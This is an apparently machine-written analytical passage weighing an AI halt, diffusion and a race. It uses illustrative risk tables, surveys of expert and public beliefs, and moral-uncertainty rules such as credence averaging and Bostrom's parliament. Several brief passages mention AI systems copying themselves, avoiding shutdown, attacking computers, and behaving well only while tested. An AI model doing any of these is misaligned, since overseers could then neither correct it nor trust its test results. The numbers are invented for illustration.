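| Halt | 2% | 8% | 10% | 80% |
| Diffusion | 8% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Race | 15% | 7% | 78% | 0% |

The halt has the highest risk of tyranny because the people enforcing it might seize power. The race has the best chance of a good future and the highest risk of extinction. A pacing plan would probably fall somewhere between the others, so leaving it out makes the choice look more abrupt than it is. The risk also depends on how carefully people build AI, as Amodei stresses, so each row describes only one version of a plan.

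A plan's score is the chance of a good future, minus e times the chance of extinction, minus t times the chance of tyranny. For a planner with t = 3, the scores are:

- Race: 0.57 − 0.15e
- Diffusion: 0.46 − 0.08e
- Halt: −0.14 − 0.02e

Racing is best if e is below about 1.6, diffusion if e is between about 1.6 and 10, and a halt if e is above 10. People who agree on every probability could therefore support any of the three plans, depending on their value of e.

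These values of e are not extreme. If the only choice were between building superintelligence and keeping life as it is, and extinction were the only danger, the extinction risk cutoff would be 1/(1 + e). In this example, a planner with a cutoff above 39% would race, and one with a cutoff below 9% would want a halt.

### Changing forecasts and values separately

Now suppose some planners are more optimistic and others more pessimistic. Each cell gives the chances of extinction, tyranny and a good AI future, in that order:

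| Forecasts | Halt | Diffusion | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1%, 8%, 11% | 1.5%, 4%, 64.5% | 2%, 7%, 91% |
| Middle | 2%, 8%, 10% | 8%, 4%, 58% | 15%, 7%, 78% |
| Pessimistic | 5%, 8%, 7% | 40%, 4%, 30% | 60%, 7%, 33% |

Planners can also have one of three sets of values. With values A (e = 1, t = 0.5), extinction is as bad as a good AI future is good, and tyranny is half as bad. With values B (e = 5, t = 3), both disasters count for much more. Values C (e = 20, t = 3) treat tyranny in the same way but make extinction four times worse than B does. The best plans are:

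| Values | Optimistic forecasts | Middle forecasts | Pessimistic forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Race | Race | Halt |
| B | Race | Diffusion | Halt |
| C | Race | Halt | Halt |

Each set of values has three pairs of forecasts to compare, which makes nine pairs in all. The plan changes in seven of them. It changes in three of the nine pairs where the forecasts are the same and only the values differ.

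All three of those changes occur with the middle forecasts. Values affect the choice of plan most for people with these forecasts, who think the danger is serious but far from certain. An optimist thinks racing adds only half a percentage point of extinction risk compared with diffusion, while raising the chance of a good future by 26.5 points. With t = 3, an optimist would give up racing only if e were above 35, and would want a halt only if e were above 131. A pessimist with the same t would want a halt at any e above 1.

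But the count of seven to three depends on the ranges chosen. Someone who gave enormous weight to future generations might set e at 1,000, and would then choose a halt under all three forecasts. If these values replaced C in the grid, changing only the forecasts would change the plan in five of nine pairs, and changing only the values would also change it in five of nine. If everyone held the middle forecasts, values would explain every disagreement.

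### How far apart are real beliefs and values?

Growiec and Prettner list published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, ranging from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to above 95%, for Yudkowsky. The extinction risk cutoffs in economists' models have a similar range, from about 0.001% to 93%.

At the ends of these ranges, beliefs and values are equally important. Suppose a planner must either build superintelligence or give it up forever:

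| Extinction risk cutoff | Risk of 0.01% | Risk of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Give it up | Give it up |
| 93% | Build | Give it up |

Changing the belief changes the decision only if the cutoff is high, and changing the cutoff changes it only if the risk is low.

But this comparison probably exaggerates how much people's values differ. The estimates come from real people, while the cutoffs come from a few models, and much of the gap between those models comes from technical choices about how to score life today. Nobody has shown that anyone has a cutoff of 0.001%.

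The range of beliefs may be misleading too, because some of the gap between low and high estimates of extinction risk could come from how people turn ignorance into a number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. If a die has a star on one side and possibly on three others, someone who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone with the same information who counts every side that could have one will say 4/6.

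People's forecasts also depend on how researchers word the question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation until 2116. Since an occupation consists mostly of tasks, the wording probably accounts for much of the 69-year gap.

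Estimates of existential risk can also shift in a single evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event where Soares gave a 13-minute talk and then discussed it with a moderator who raised counterarguments. The average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Soares co-wrote the study, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him, but the result suggests that newcomers don't hold their estimates very firmly.

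Two people with the same estimate of extinction risk may have different beliefs. Growiec and Prettner show this by splitting the risk into four events: transformative AI arrives, it takes over, its goals are wrong from the start, or its goals go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If each event has a 50% chance, the total risk is about 19%. The total is about 20% if transformative AI is certain to arrive but has a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of having bad goals from the start, and a 50% chance of going wrong later. Yet the chance of having transformative AI that stays under human control is 25% in the first case and 70% in the second.

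A planner with the 70% forecast has much more reason to build, even if both planners have the same values. Researchers who matched people only by their overall estimate of doom would wrongly attribute this disagreement to values.

### Dividing the credit

Even with perfect measurements, nobody could say in general what share of the gap between plans comes from values. Suppose Ann has middle forecasts and values A, so she wants to race, while Ben has pessimistic forecasts and values C, so he wants a halt. Adopting either Ben's forecasts or his values would be enough to make Ann support a halt, so each difference seems to explain the whole disagreement.

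The result also depends on whose views change. Ben would still want a halt if he adopted only Ann's forecasts or only her values, so persuading him would require changing both, while changing either would be enough to persuade Ann.

This happens because a plan's score multiplies beliefs by values. Raising the risk of extinction by ten percentage points lowers the score by 0.1 if e is 1 and by 2 if e is 20. Since the loss is the product of the added risk and e, there is no way to divide it into a part due to the risk and a part due to e.

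One way to get a single answer is to average over the two possible orders, which would attribute half the gap to Ann's and Ben's forecasts and half to their values. This divides the gap fairly, but it doesn't identify which argument would end the dispute. To find that argument, it is more useful to ask what would change a particular person's plan.

People may also fit their beliefs to their values. Someone who badly wants their country to win may find reasons to think that superintelligence is easy to control. Researchers who compared this person with a supporter of a halt would find a large difference in forecasts and might conclude that values hardly mattered, even though values had shaped the forecasts. Conversely, a person who becomes convinced that nobody can stop AI from replacing humans may start to think that replacement would be good.

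### What divides people who have discussed it at length

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 who were skeptical. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris et al., 2024) reports that the participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating, and that half of the skeptics put in 80 hours or more. The median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the skeptical group.

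Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement. The median participant in each group also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450.

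Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the gap to different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, and they were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. These are disagreements about how to form beliefs, not value cruxes, but further facts may still not settle them quickly. One of the best questions the participants found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

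Different forecasts do not always lead to different plans. One skeptic thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both risks were far too high. Someone with a cutoff of 10% would have chosen a different policy for each.

The skeptics also said real demonstrations of dangerous AI would persuade them more than theory. AI agents have since attacked other companies' computers, so researchers could ask the same 22 people again and see how much their forecasts and the plans they support have changed.

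In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the sources of disagreement among guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break the guests' arguments into premises and classify each as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value. Guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treated human extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about how quickly AI would become capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

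Values explained more of the disagreement when guests discussed AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cited evidence that it made people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered, which further studies of loneliness could not settle.

The result for existential risk is not very surprising, because "How dangerous is AI?" is mainly a request for a forecast. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree that extinction is unacceptable and still disagree about whether to accept a 2% chance of it. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left 42.5% of their value premises implicit, compared with about 5% of their forecasts. The language models inferred many of these implicit premises, but they could not recover a value that had shaped a speaker's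 opinion without being part of the argument.

The best survey evidence linking beliefs to plans comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field asked 111 AI experts when people should build AI that is better than the best human scientists: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Their answers were closely related to their beliefs about risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts who wanted such AI soon rated the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly at 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

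Field also found that 63% of the experts knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek things like power and self-preservation. Experts who were less familiar with such ideas were less worried, so he suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read about AI safety. When Field gave the experts short texts, including part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, their opinions hardly changed.

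One statement in the survey was clearly about morality: that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about. About 57% agreed, and the answers had little connection with the experts' other beliefs, which suggests that concern for AI welfare does not divide the camps. Field did not ask about extinction risk cutoffs, future generations, liberty or national loyalty, so the survey can't show whether those values do. Only about 10% of the people he contacted replied, so the sample may not be typical even of AI experts.

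### Measuring values and beliefs together

No published study seems to have measured people's forecasts for each plan, their values and their preferred plan together. In one that came close, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked American voters and AI experts to rate separately the likelihood and severity of 18 harms from AI. Voters rated the harms as both likelier and more severe than experts did, and the gap was about twice as large for severity (0.65 against 0.31 in the statistical model). Voters also wanted slower development.

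A severity rating is partly a value judgment and partly a forecast of how many people a disaster would hurt, so these ratings are some evidence that values matter, but not a clean measure of them. The researchers also compared voters with experts as groups, so the results don't show that the individuals who rated harms as more severe were the ones who wanted to slow down.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative US survey from 2023. Support for slowing AI development or banning some kinds of AI was higher among people who saw more risk in AI and among people who trusted the government, and lower among people who trusted AI companies. Trust is largely a belief about how an institution will behave, but someone may also distrust the government because they value being left alone. Researchers cannot tell these reasons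 apart without asking about them separately.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some people worry about AI because they think it is powerful. People who share that belief might still disagree about whether their own army should have it first or nobody should have it. Attitudes toward military force also helped explain support for uses such as intelligence analysis and logistics. The study provides the clearest sign in these surveys that the same belief about risk can support opposite plans, although military AI is a much broader subject than superintelligence.

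Researchers could test this directly by asking people which plan they prefer and what they expect from each. They could then give everyone the same hypothetical forecasts, such as the middle ones in the model, and ask again which plan they prefer. Any remaining disagreement would be about values, unless people refused to accept the forecasts even for the sake of argument. Repeating the experiment with optimistic and pessimistic forecasts would show whether values matter most when forecasts are in the middle range.

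### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

Amodei's change of position in 2026 came closer to a natural experiment. In June, he wrote that safety advocates had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls, which were not enough but had seemed like all that was possible. In September, he called for slower development. Three months is a short time for basic values to change, and his stated aims stayed much the same. He still hoped AI would cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also wanted to keep AI away from authoritarian powers, as before.

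Amodei attributed the change in his plan to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack. He called the speed of progress a warning sign in the interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. If his account is right, new beliefs changed his plan while his values stayed the same.

Amodei also thought researchers could make much better use of extra time than they could have in 2023, which made a delay more valuable. A planner might therefore move toward pacing even if their estimate of extinction risk had not changed.

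Commercial interest is another possible explanation. Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei called for a slowdown and, as Karpf notes, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, so it might have wanted to slow the race to stay ahead. This would not explain why Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favorably, unless they hoped a slowdown would help them catch up. But if commercial interest can explain support from both the leader and its rivals, their support is weak evidence that commercial interest motivated them.

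Employees may also have pushed their leaders to act. More than a thousand had signed the July letter on pacing, and Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that an Anthropic employee had quit over safety days before the September essay. If so, Amodei's own beliefs might have mattered less than his need to keep his staff. But the employees presumably had their own reasons, so a change in their beliefs could still have started the process.

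Or the leaders may not have changed their plans much at all, since they can support a slowdown in principle without doing anything about it. Anthropic's training delay is some evidence against this (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Lifland estimates that the delay will gain only two or three days, so Anthropic did not give up much to show that it was serious.

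These explanations predict different behavior. If Amodei mainly wants to protect Anthropic's lead, he should lose interest in pacing once a competitor overtakes it. If he is mainly worried about alignment, he should keep supporting a slowdown, whoever is ahead, until researchers make real progress on the problem.

Even if new beliefs caused the whole change, values could still have determined who changed their minds. Suppose planners accept the middle forecasts for a halt and diffusion, and the 7% risk of tyranny from racing, but are unsure how likely a race is to cause extinction. With values A, racing is best if the extinction risk is below about 21%. The limit is 11% with values B and 6% with values C. If an incident raised everyone's estimate from 10% to 12%, only planners with values B would change their minds, because those with values A would still favor racing and those with values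 C would already have wanted a halt.

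## Choosing a plan when unsure which values are right

A planner may accept the middle forecasts and still not know which plan to support, because she is unsure how bad extinction and tyranny would be. This is moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral view is correct. Better forecasts would not remove it. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a government that must decide whether to tax carbon. Its members know how much the tax would cost people today and how much it would help people later, but they don't know how to weigh one against the other.

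Suppose the planner thinks values A have a 50% chance of being right, values B 30% and values C 20%. Philosophers call these probabilities credences. With the middle forecasts, the three plans score as follows:

| Values | Credence | Halt | Diffusion | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.595 |
| B | 30% | −0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| C | 20% | −0.54 | −1.14 | −2.43 |

### Following the likeliest view

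The simplest rule is to act on the view one finds likeliest. Here that is A, so the planner would race.

This rule depends on how she counts views. Suppose she notices that values A come in two versions, with tyranny slightly worse under one than under the other, and finds them equally likely. A race is the better plan under both, and she is as confident as before that one of them is right. But each version now has a credence of only 25%, so B becomes her most likely view, and under the rule she should choose diffusion. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a serious defect, since any view can be divided this way.

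Another rule, choosing the plan most likely to be best, also ignores how much she could lose by being wrong. It still picks the race, which has a 50% chance of being best. She would lose 0.115 by choosing diffusion over the race if A is right, but 1.29, about eleven times as much, by choosing the race over diffusion if C is right.

### Averaging the scores

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it on a given moral view. In this example, it is the plan's score on that view. The planner averages each plan's scores, weighting each score by her credence in the view. Diffusion gets 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.2 × (−1.14), or 0.03. The halt gets −0.16 and the race −0.24, so by this rule she should choose diffusion.

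The rule can favor a plan that she is certain is not the best one. If she had 60% credence in A and 40% in C, one view would favor a race and the other a halt, but diffusion would have the highest average. MacAskill and colleagues defend this kind of choice with the case of Susan, who doesn't know whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. She has three options: one is right if it matters but extremely wrong if it doesn't, another is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. The third option seems the sensible choice, even though she knows it is slightly wrong.

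Diffusion wins here partly because of the invented numbers. With B's credence fixed at 30%, the halt would win if C's credence were above about 38%, and the race would win if it were below about 0.6%. With the optimistic or the pessimistic forecasts, all three sets of values agree on a plan, so she would not need a rule for moral uncertainty.

### Putting the views on a common scale

Averaging makes sense only if a point on one view's scale is worth the same as a point on another's. Sometimes there seems to be no way to tell. Prioritarians, for example, give more weight to helping people who are badly off than to helping people who are well off. Compared with someone who gives everyone equal weight, they might care more about the badly off or less about the well off, and their ranking of options would be the same either way.

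The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested giving each view's worst option a 0 and its best option a 1. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to rescale each view's scores so that every set has the same variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If a view only ranks the options, without indicating how much better one is than another, they would award points by rank.

| Rule | Halt | Diffusion | Race |
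|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the original scores | −0.16 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| Each view scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Each view given equal variance | −0.76 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Points by rank (2, 1, 0) | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Diffusion wins or ties under all four. The last row is a tie because rankings omit the strength of preferences, so C's strong objection to racing counts the same as A's mild preference for it.

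MacAskill and colleagues object that a scale from 0 to 1 ignores the options between the best and the worst. Suppose the scale covers every choice a person could conceivably face. Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act condemns 10 billion people to lives of agony. She gives 1% to a view on which breaking an absolute rule, such as the rule against lying, is the worst thing anyone can do. The scale makes lying as bad on the second view as condemning those 10 billion people is on the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. Equal variance reduces this problem because it shrinks the large spread of a view that puts nearly every act at the top or bottom of its scale.

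Applying the scale only to the available options causes a different problem. Suppose the planner's credences are 51%, 29% and 20%. With all three plans available, diffusion scores 0.83 and the race scores 0.57. Then China rules out any treaty, so a halt is no longer possible. Each view now gives 1 to its preferred remaining plan and 0 to the other, and the race wins by 0.51 to 0.49. She would switch to racing because she lost an option she was not going to choose. Giving each view equal variance leads to the same reversal. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept such reversals because nobody could work out a scale covering every conceivable option.

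Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that following the likeliest view can lead to a series of choices that is worse by the standards of every view the person takes seriously, and that equal variance has the same defect. Suppose a planner wavers between two views. While she leans toward one, she makes a choice that gains 1 by its standards and loses 10 by the other's. Later she leans the other way and does the reverse, so her two choices together lose 9 by the standards of each view.

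### Letting the views bargain

Bostrom (2009) proposed a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. He offered it as a metaphor and did not think it was exactly right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the idea using a voting rule under which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

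If the delegates in the example cannot agree, this rule amounts to a lottery with a 50% chance of a race, 30% of diffusion and 20% of a halt. They can compare that lottery with a deal:

| Delegates for | Value of the lottery | Value of diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| B | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| C | −1.67 | −1.14 |

Diffusion is the only one of the three plans that all the delegates prefer to the lottery. They can agree on this without comparing one view's points with another's.

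The result depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If the default were a race, A's delegates would have no reason to compromise. Even if the default were the lottery, A's delegates would reject diffusion if they had 60% of the seats and B's had nearly all the rest, because the lottery would be worth 0.54 to them.

Bostrom has suggested that the person-affecting view might be one caucus in such a parliament. In the earlier timing example, it might bargain with an impersonal caucus and settle on a wait of about 20 years, between the 9.5 years that is best on the person-affecting view and the 39 that is best on the impersonal one. That would raise humanity's chance of survival about three-quarters as much as waiting 39 years would.

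Sometimes a planner can divide her resources among options instead of choosing one. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their money among charities in proportion to their credence in the moral views that recommend each one. A government could split a research budget this way, but it could not enforce 20% of a worldwide halt.

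### When a 1% credence decides the matter

Suppose the planner assigns 60% probability to A, 39% to B, and 1% to a view that puts enormous weight on future generations. On this view, extinction is 1,000 times as bad as a good AI future is good, and tyranny is three times as bad.

| Rule | Halt | Diffusion | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the original scores | −0.27 | −0.48 | −1.21 |
| Each view scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

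Averaging now favors a halt, although the planner is 99% sure that a halt is the worst of the three plans. If she keeps her credences in A and B in the same proportion, the halt wins whenever her credence in the high-stakes view is above about 0.64%. On the 0-to-1 scale, that credence would have to be above about 66%.

This may be the right response to what is at stake. Suppose she had no moral doubts but thought there was a 1% chance that humanity had a vast future ahead. The arithmetic could be identical, and few people would think it strange to take that chance seriously. MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral and factual uncertainty should be treated the same way, partly because people cannot always tell them apart. Someone may be unsure whether a chicken counts as a person without knowing whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter. If the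 two kinds of doubt were treated differently, she would have to find out which one she had before deciding what to eat, and that would be odd.

Averaging is vulnerable to more extreme views, which can determine the choice at even smaller credences. For a view on which extinction is a million times as bad as a good AI future is good, a credence of 0.00064% would be enough to favor a halt. High-stakes views can also make averaging favor a race, as would happen if the planner moved one percentage point of credence from B to a view on which a good AI future is worth 1,000 instead of 1.

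The rule fails when a view has infinite stakes. If a plan has some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right, its average is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues reply that factual uncertainty raises the same problem, since nobody can completely rule out an infinitely good heaven. They are right that the problem isn't specific to their treatment of moral uncertainty, but their reply doesn't tell the planner how to choose.

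A high-stakes view should count for more than its credence alone would suggest, because ignoring stakes leads to the same mistakes as following the most likely view. But in this example the choice depends on whether a credence is above or below 0.64%, and nobody can measure their moral beliefs that precisely. The planner therefore has good reason to look for a plan that is less sensitive to that credence.

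### Comparing one view's stakes with another's

The high-stakes view dominates only because of how the example matches its scale to the others. The table gives a good AI future the same value under every view and lets the badness of extinction vary. It could instead make extinction as bad as A implies under every view, and a good AI future would then be worth only a thousandth as much under the high-stakes view as under the others. That view would still rank the plans in the same order, but its scores would all be 1,000 times smaller, and averaging would favor diffusion.

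MacAskill and colleagues suggest dividing one's credence between such readings when unsure which is right. If the planner split her 1% evenly, diffusion would be the better choice. If she gave more than about 64% of it to the reading on which extinction is a far greater loss, the halt would be better.

Sometimes one way to compare the stakes across moral views is clearly more natural than the others. MacAskill and colleagues compare a view that counts only people alive now with an impersonal view, which counts everyone who will ever live. The two views agree about choices that affect only people alive now, so the value of helping one such person is a natural common unit. In that unit, extinction is a much greater loss on the impersonal view. A planner who takes the impersonal view even slightly seriously therefore can't easily dismiss its high stakes as an accident of scaling.

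But even a natural comparison can give strange results. MacAskill and colleagues report an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden about whether to maximize total or average happiness. Suppose a policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, expected choiceworthiness favors the policy unless the planner is more than 99.9999999916% sure that average happiness is what matters.

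Makins argues in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that two problems, comparing views and keeping one view from outweighing all the others, both come from how such rules assign values to options under each theory. If he is right, changing the scale afterward doesn't fix the cause. The comparison is even harder for someone who believes that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent. This belief may only rank the plans, in which case any number for how much worse a race is would be made up.

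### Keeping options open

Someone unsure of her values has a reason to avoid decisions she could not reverse. Suppose she would learn during a pause whether A, B or C was right, and the forecasts would stay the same. She could then choose the best plan for those values, which is worth 0.21 on average, compared with 0.03 for choosing diffusion now. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.18 to learn the answer, or 18% of the difference between life as it is and a good AI future. But philosophers have long argued about future generations without agreeing. If the pause had a 10% chance of settling the question, it would be worth only about 0.02.

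Every camp can say its plan keeps options open. Supporters of a halt point out that extinction is permanent. Supporters of racing fear that a rival could impose a lasting tyranny. Opponents of a halt fear that its enforcers could do the same, or that nobody would ever lift the ban.

Bostrom suggests that a temporary ban could last indefinitely if people supported launching superintelligence in principle but postponed it whenever the date came, like someone who resolves to go swimming but balks at the cold water each time. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it happening if a single international body had broad power over the timing.

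With the middle forecasts, the chance of extinction or lasting tyranny is 10% under a halt, 12% under diffusion and 22% under a race. The halt also has an 80% chance of leaving life as it is. If more than 2.5% of those cases turned into a permanent ban, the halt would be more likely than diffusion to end in one of the three irreversible failures. Above 15%, it would also be more likely than a race to do so.

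But a good AI future may also be irreversible, since people may be unable to get rid of superintelligence once they have built it. If that also counts as closing off options, the halt keeps more options open than diffusion unless at least 62.5% of those cases become permanent bans. The argument for reversibility therefore depends on which lost options matter, which the planner is unsure about. A 60-year ban is permanent for most people alive now, but someone who cares equally about all generations may see it as a short delay.

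### Compromises that several views could accept

Bostrom and colleagues try to avoid choosing between moral views by looking for changes that would be improvements from many starting points. More work on AI safety is a good example because reducing the risk of extinction raises a plan's score on all three sets of values, though by 20 times as much on C as on A. A pause is more controversial because it also delays the benefits, so its terms matter.

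A compromise could include an end date for a pause. A pause that expires unless governments renew it favors people who want to build superintelligence, because they only have to block the renewal. A pause that continues until governments lift it, like the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, favors people who want to wait. A compromise might begin with a fixed period and require a larger majority for each successive extension, so a permanent ban would need very broad support.

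Bostrom also thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it comes from a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence disreputable. He describes a more limited deal as well, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a set period while inspectors check that their biggest AI data centers are idle. Both countries could work on urgent safety problems during that time without setting up a permanent system of global enforcement.

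The safety tests that Bostrom imagines, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, could also decide when a pause ends. In his model, developers start by considering seven levels of risk equally likely: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. The following figures leave out any safety improvements between tests:

| Consecutive passes | Average estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
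| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 8 | 4% |

If the only alternative were never to launch, someone with values A would accept a risk of up to 50%, someone with values B about 17%, and someone with values C just under 5%. They would launch after one, two and eight passes respectively. They could all support the same tests but disagree about how many passes to require.

A planner with the original credences would average the three views and require two passes. With the 1% credence in the high-stakes view, she would require four. That view would still affect her decision, but it would no longer force her to switch from diffusion to a worldwide halt.

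Tests are useful only if the results are accurate and decision-makers act on them. A dangerous system that recognized it was being tested could behave well until its release, and a company behind its competitors might find reasons to ignore a failed test. People with values C would have good reason to insist that someone other than the developer run the tests.

Bostrom sums up his plan for a fast approach and a late pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone with values A might like the speed and someone with values C the pause. But the bargain favors people who want speed, because they get it immediately, while people who want caution have to trust that the pause will happen. When the pause is due, companies would have a reason to skip it, because they would have a valuable product ready and competitors close behind. A law passed now that required the pause and the tests could make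 the bargain fairer.

Bostrom also chose the length of the pause to suit people alive now, so those who give weight to future generations would probably want a longer one and might object to speeding up at all.

### One person's doubts and many people's disagreements

Now suppose that everyone is certain of their values. Half the public holds values A, 30% holds B and 20% holds C. These percentages match the planner's credences, but running the same calculation and imposing the result would be a mistake.

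One reason is that people can misrepresent their values. If a government averaged everyone's scores, people with values C could switch its choice from diffusion to a halt by claiming that extinction was 36 times as bad as a good AI future is good, when they thought it was 20 times as bad. People with values A could then exaggerate in reply. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a planner weighing her own doubts doesn't face this problem, because theories are not agents and cannot vote tactically.

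People, unlike moral theories, can also have a legitimate complaint about how a decision was made, because a government can wrong citizens by ignoring them. A political procedure has to give citizens a hearing, protect their rights if they lose, and let them try again later, which no choice of scale can do.

Different voting procedures can also lead to different plans. If 49% of voters held values A, 31% B and 20% C, the race would win if each person voted for one plan. But diffusion would beat the race 51% to 49% in a head-to-head vote, because supporters of a halt would prefer diffusion to the race. People who expect to lose under one procedure have an incentive to argue for another, so people should agree on the procedure before they know which plan it would favor.

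A chief executive who is unsure about her own values might reasonably use a rule for moral uncertainty to decide what to argue for. But giving the public's opinion a 30% weight in her own deliberations does not give the public a vote. If a legislature set the pass mark for a safety test, she could argue for requiring two passes, but she would have to wait for eight if the legislature required eight.
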